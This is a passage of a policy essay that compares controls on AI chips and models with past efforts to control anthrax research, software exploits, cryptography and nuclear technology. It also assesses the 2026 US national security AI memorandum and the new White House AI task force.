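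A National Research Council panel reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not properly explored this possibility. The spores in the letters did not come straight from the flask, so if the flask was the source, someone would have had to grow a new batch from it. The panel could not say whether this work took a few days or several months, or how much skill it required. It was not asked to judge the police evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

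These doubts matter a great deal to the case against Ivins but less to the question of how the technology spread, because whoever sent the letters most likely got the Ames strain from one of the about 20 laboratories known to have it. The panel did want a closer look at inconsistent traces of the strain's DNA from an overseas site linked to a terrorist group. The government responded to the attacks by paying for far more research on dangerous germs. By 2007 the Government Accountability Office counted 15 American laboratories at the highest level of containment, including at least one still being planned, compared with five before the attacks. The new research may have improved the country's defences, but it also gave many more people access to the germs.

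### Peter Williams

According to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025), Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s. He later ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its closest intelligence allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He had sold at least eight exploits or parts of exploits to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

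In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods (Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*). The broker had promised him up to $4 million for the tools, while Trenchant put its own loss at $35 million.

His lawyers said the tools were not classified, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026). Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that they also said he had chosen the tools he thought "least likely to create harm". He could not have known which tools those were, since he had no control over what the broker's customers did with them. The public still does not know which tools he sold or whether anyone used them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on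 Operation Zero the same month.

### Using a capability and restricting it

An agency that builds a dangerous capability for itself has to train people who can later leave and store the results where a thief might reach them. It usually also shares the results with contractors, allies or other laboratories. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the material in any year. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is then about 10 per cent with 10 people and 63 per cent with 100. Better vetting would lower these figures, but Williams had passed the checks for a career in intelligence.

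Using a capability can also conflict with restricting it. Reporting the flaw that EternalBlue exploited would have protected Windows users everywhere, but the NSA would have lost one of its best sources. The agency had faced a similar conflict over encryption, when the weak ciphers it preferred for foreigners later left Americans exposed. In each case the agency got most of the benefit and other people bore much of the risk. An English hospital has no vote on the American board that decides whether to keep a flaw secret, which is a good reason to expect the board to keep some flaws secret too long.

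The agencies have a serious defence. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament", since Russia and China would keep using theirs. The intelligence from EternalBlue may have been very useful, although only people with access to the secret files can compare it with the damage. Anthrax research at Fort Detrick contributed to vaccines, and scientists there helped to analyse the anthrax letters.

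Civil nuclear aid gave suppliers influence as well as goodwill. Fuhrmann found that suppliers mostly helped their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies. Washington could threaten South Korea's reactor loan in 1975 only because it had offered nuclear help. Such influence lasts only while the recipient still needs something from the supplier. South Korea still wanted its second power reactor, whereas India already had the Cirus reactor and could fuel it without Canada.

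## What AI shares with the technologies that were controlled

Canada lost its hold over India's Cirus reactor because India could fuel the reactor without help. Suppliers' influence over AI will depend on similar details, which differ sharply between AI chips and trained models, the two things governments are trying to control. The chips are among the hardest goods in the world to make, while a trained model is a set of files. The table compares both with three technologies that security agencies have tried to control since 1945.

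| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Pathogens | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None | A sample of the germ, for some strains | Chipmaking machines and special memory | Thousands of chips to train, about ten to run |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled dual-use item | More than 800 foreign products by 1999 | About 20 laboratories for the anthrax strain posted in 2001 | One to three companies at many steps | A few companies at the frontier, with free models months behind |
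| Ease of copying | Low, since every bomb needs new material | Very high | High for a skilled microbiologist, since germs multiply | Very low | Very high for anyone with the weights |
| Visibility | High for reactors, low for centrifuge plants | Almost none | Low | High for big data centres, low for a few hundred chips | High during a large training run, low afterwards |
| Civilian demand | Moderate for power, almost none for bomb material | Small until the web, then nearly universal | Moderate, for vaccines and medical research | Very high | Very high |
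| Agreement on the danger | Strong | Weak | Strong on weapons, weaker on research | Weak | Weak, except on hacking |

The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that running a model takes far less equipment than training it. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months to train its V3 model. The finished model has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece could hold it, though a user would want a few more. A state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone who copies a model's weights skips training, the step that needs large numbers of scarce chips.

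Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a large model while someone is training it, but very little chance of finding a copy afterwards, because the copy can run on ten chips, which draw only about 13 kilowatts.

Few companies make the strongest models. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Officials can deal with three companies one at a time. But Chinese companies give away models that are only months behind the strongest ones, so a year after an ability first appears, it may be available from many sources.

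Commercial pressure did more than the courts to end the encryption controls, and it is much stronger for AI. Nuclear suppliers rarely faced it. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), and hardly any civilian customers need bomb-grade uranium. By contrast, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, ordinary businesses lost a product they were using.

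Governments agree much less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. In 2024 Vermeer wrote that predictions of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear war scenarios, which made them a poor basis for an agreement. Hacking has since given governments a more concrete worry. It was the reason for the June shutdown, and in October China proposed banning exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code. But both governments presumably want such tools for their own spies, so they may not give them up even if they agree that the tools are dangerous.

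### The quarrel over the nuclear comparison

People who favour nuclear-style control of AI point first to chips. Developers need huge numbers of them to train the strongest models, and very few companies can make them. Governments could therefore treat chips roughly as they treat enriched uranium, by licensing sales and checking where the chips end up.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals of this kind. In "Chips for Peace", named after Atoms for Peace, Cullen O'Keefe suggests that a group of countries regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI and withhold chips from countries that don't join. Baker, who studied how governments verified nuclear arms treaties, thinks an AI treaty could become no harder to verify than those were, if inspectors focus on chips and someone develops the methods in time.

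An article in AI Frontiers rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that AI is useful for almost everything, so the comparison puts too much weight on weapons and too little on economic benefits. It also argues that suppliers have no equivalent of uranium to withhold, because smugglers move chips, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The article adds that even an old, crude bomb transforms its owner's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

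Advanced chips are harder to make than bomb material, at least for now. Uranium ore is fairly common, and bombs are scarce because enriching the ore is difficult. But by Kemp's account, ordinary machine tools have been good enough to make a basic enrichment centrifuge since the 1970s or 1980s. Only one company sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and China has spent years trying to build its own. Smuggling doesn't prove that chips can't be controlled, since China had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips.

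The gradual value of AI also partly supports the case for controls. If a crude bomb is nearly as useful as a good one, a single failure mostly defeats the purpose of a control. But a country with half as many chips, or a slightly worse model, is somewhat worse off, so a leaky control on AI can still be worth having. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls gain time, and asks how a government plans to use it.

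The article is more convincing about general use. It recommends learning from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set safety standards for things that millions of people use every day. Such standards would suit most AI products, but they would do much less against a foreign intelligence service that wants a model for breaking into power grids, because they mainly bind companies that want to sell their products openly.

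### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The lessons from the 1940s are mostly discouraging. Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and concludes that developers should not put off safety research until just before a breakthrough in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Other researchers look at the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage would look just as unfair to its rivals.

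Studies of international bodies often take the IAEA as a model, but most also stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement. One study uses a mathematical model of a technology race to show that spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. The most optimistic studies concern nuclear power stations. They recommend requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level, and to report accidents and near misses.

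Hatz finds that researchers "consistently" discuss the differences between AI and nuclear technology, but does not count how many do. The differences they raise most often are that AI is software, changes quickly, is led by private companies, would be hard to inspect, and poses risks that governments disagree about. The sample probably overrepresents researchers who find the comparison useful. Hatz left out works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and critics who thought nuclear history irrelevant would have had little reason to examine one.

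Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even where the technologies differ, because nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, examples of what failed, and a reminder that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful weapon. That is fair, but a government that wants to copy a particular control has to know why it worked. Failures are no easier to learn from. The Baruch Plan failed once, as the Cold War was starting, and nobody can test whether it would have succeeded if Stalin had been less suspicious.

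### How long a chip control lasts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power each year, so chip controls gradually become less effective at restricting any particular ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That means it was falling by a factor of roughly 3 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

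Suppose that a buyer has a fixed budget that would just pay for a certain training run if chips were freely on sale, and that a control leaves the buyer with a tenth of the computing. At a factor of three, the run needs a third of the original computing after one year and a ninth after two. The buyer can afford it shortly after that. More generally, if the control divides the buyer's computing by *k* and the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the delay in years is:

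*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *r*

| Computing the control leaves the buyer | Factor of 1.8 a year | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5.3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| A tenth | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| A hundredth | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |

The column for a factor of ten goes beyond Epoch's range, in case AI systems greatly speed up research on algorithms.

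Real controls vary widely in how much computing power they cut. The broker who reportedly sold $50 million worth of servers for $103 million roughly halved what his customer's money could buy, a delay of seven or eight months at a factor of three a year. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is much tighter for large projects. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H100s in one data centre before anyone needs a licence. If it had no other chips and wanted to match a training run on 100,000 H100s, the rule would cut its computing power by a factor of 132 and delay it by about 4.4 years.

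Most buyers would probably wait less than this. If the chips still on sale do 30 per cent more work per dollar each year, the combined factor is 3.9 (3 × 1.3), and the delay for a buyer left with a tenth of the computing falls from 2.1 years to 1.7. A buyer can also copy some abilities by distillation, or wait for another company to publish a model's weights. The wait for such abilities may be only a few months, even for a buyer with few chips for training.

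The wait could be longer because the buyer has to learn the better methods, which leading companies increasingly keep to themselves. Epoch measured progress by how well models released up to 2023 predicted text, so the rate may be different for a particular skill such as hacking.

The formula deals with one ability at a time. While the buyer waits, the country that imposed the control can apply the same improved algorithms to far more chips. A control might therefore delay a rival's access to any given ability by at most two years and still keep the rival two years behind. That lead would matter a lot in a military competition, but it would not help much if the ability were dangerous in anyone's hands.

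### Different controls for different futures

Vermeer thinks the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI continues to need expensive equipment that governments can monitor, they could borrow from nuclear control, perhaps by setting up a body like the IAEA. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave it mostly to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and cheap to make. For that case, he warns against copying the encryption controls, because they depended on restricting software and put national security in conflict with economic interests. He would look instead at how biologists have handled genetic engineering.

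His main example is a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they made a microbe that caused cancer. About 140 people met to discuss the risks, and the work resumed under agreed restrictions. Five Soviet scientists joined the consensus. At the time, their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret state programme whose scientists went on to use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can restrain themselves, but not that they can restrain such a programme.

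The same approach later failed to stop one Chinese researcher, who announced in 2018 that he had created the first babies with edited genomes. His work broke his country's rules and went against public warnings from other scientists. Some colleagues knew of his plans and did not stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

AI now fits two of Vermeer's cases. A company that wants to train a leading model needs scarce equipment, but within months somebody else may be able to download a model with similar abilities and run it on about ten chips. It would make sense for governments to restrict each dangerous ability at first, use the months before it spreads to repair the software or strengthen the defences it threatens, and then assume that everyone has it.

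### Agencies that are also customers

Governments invented nuclear weapons and kept nearly all the expertise under their own control, whereas American security agencies buy AI from private companies. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses how the government is trying to manage this dependence. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" the technology.

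The agencies are also short of people who understand AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs them to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster. It also orders work on a reserve of outside experts, but sets no target for the size of either group. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill from May, has sections on a technology fellowship and on a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports.

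Trump's memorandum aimed mainly to get the agencies to use more AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy. Either way, the agencies have a strong interest in the technology's success. Some of their new duties suit them well. The memorandum directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to help willing companies protect their models, for example by sharing intelligence about attackers and helping vet staff.

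Another instruction could make control harder by requiring the agencies to ensure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. A commander could reasonably want this, so that a supplier cannot switch off a model in the middle of an operation, but the June shutdown worked only because Anthropic could switch its models off. If agencies keep copies that no company can disable, thieves will also have more places to steal them from, and the NSA has already lost its own hacking tools.

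The government's quarrel with Anthropic shows how the roles of customer and regulator can conflict. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. One week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models because of a jailbreak. The order may have been unrelated to the dispute, but a company in that position has some reason to wonder whether safety is the real motive. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide which uses are off limits.

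### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, runs it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the job gives Clayton a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy as well as security.

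The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, will work out how companies should warn the government of hacks and jailbreaks. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the group also commissioned a study of AI's risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws. The group relies on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

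This is less like control by intelligence agencies than Clayton's title suggests. He has said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing under existing law. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes limiting regulation as one of the group's purposes. Its members also come from an administration divided over regulation. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and the Trump adviser David Sacks worry that new rules would slow development and reduce competition. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reports that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington by mid-October, but the group had held only one official meeting by then.

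### Should security agencies be in charge?

Security agencies know things that a civilian regulator would not. They may learn that a foreign laboratory is close to developing a dangerous capability, or that a foreign service is trying to steal a model's weights. Testing whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon also requires knowing which answers are right, and much of that information is classified. The agencies already have staff with clearances, secure buildings and long experience of protecting sensitive material from other states.

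The agencies' record gives several reasons for doubt. The NSA preferred ciphers it could break and kept the flaw behind EternalBlue to itself for years. An agency that discovers a model is good at breaking into foreign networks will want to use it as well as restrict it. Secrecy would also make the agency's mistakes harder to catch. Officials on the equities board don't publish how many software flaws they withhold, and they might be no more open about AI models. Horowitz adds that holding commanders responsible for how they use AI works only if the people enforcing the rules respect other institutions' checks on them. He doubts that many people trust the current White House to respect those checks.

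Foreign governments would also object to inspectors from an intelligence service. IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear plants in rival countries partly because they don't work for one. China is unlikely to let a body run by America's intelligence chief into its data centres, and even allies might hesitate.

Splitting the work between security agencies and a civilian body would answer most of these objections. The security agencies could help protect model weights, watch foreign projects and run the tests that need classified knowledge, while the civilian body decided, under published rules, which models companies may sell. Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel office and helps lead the task force, told Curi that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. Somebody would still have to oversee the security agencies' own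 use of AI, and Congress is the obvious candidate because it controls their budgets and its intelligence committees can see classified files.
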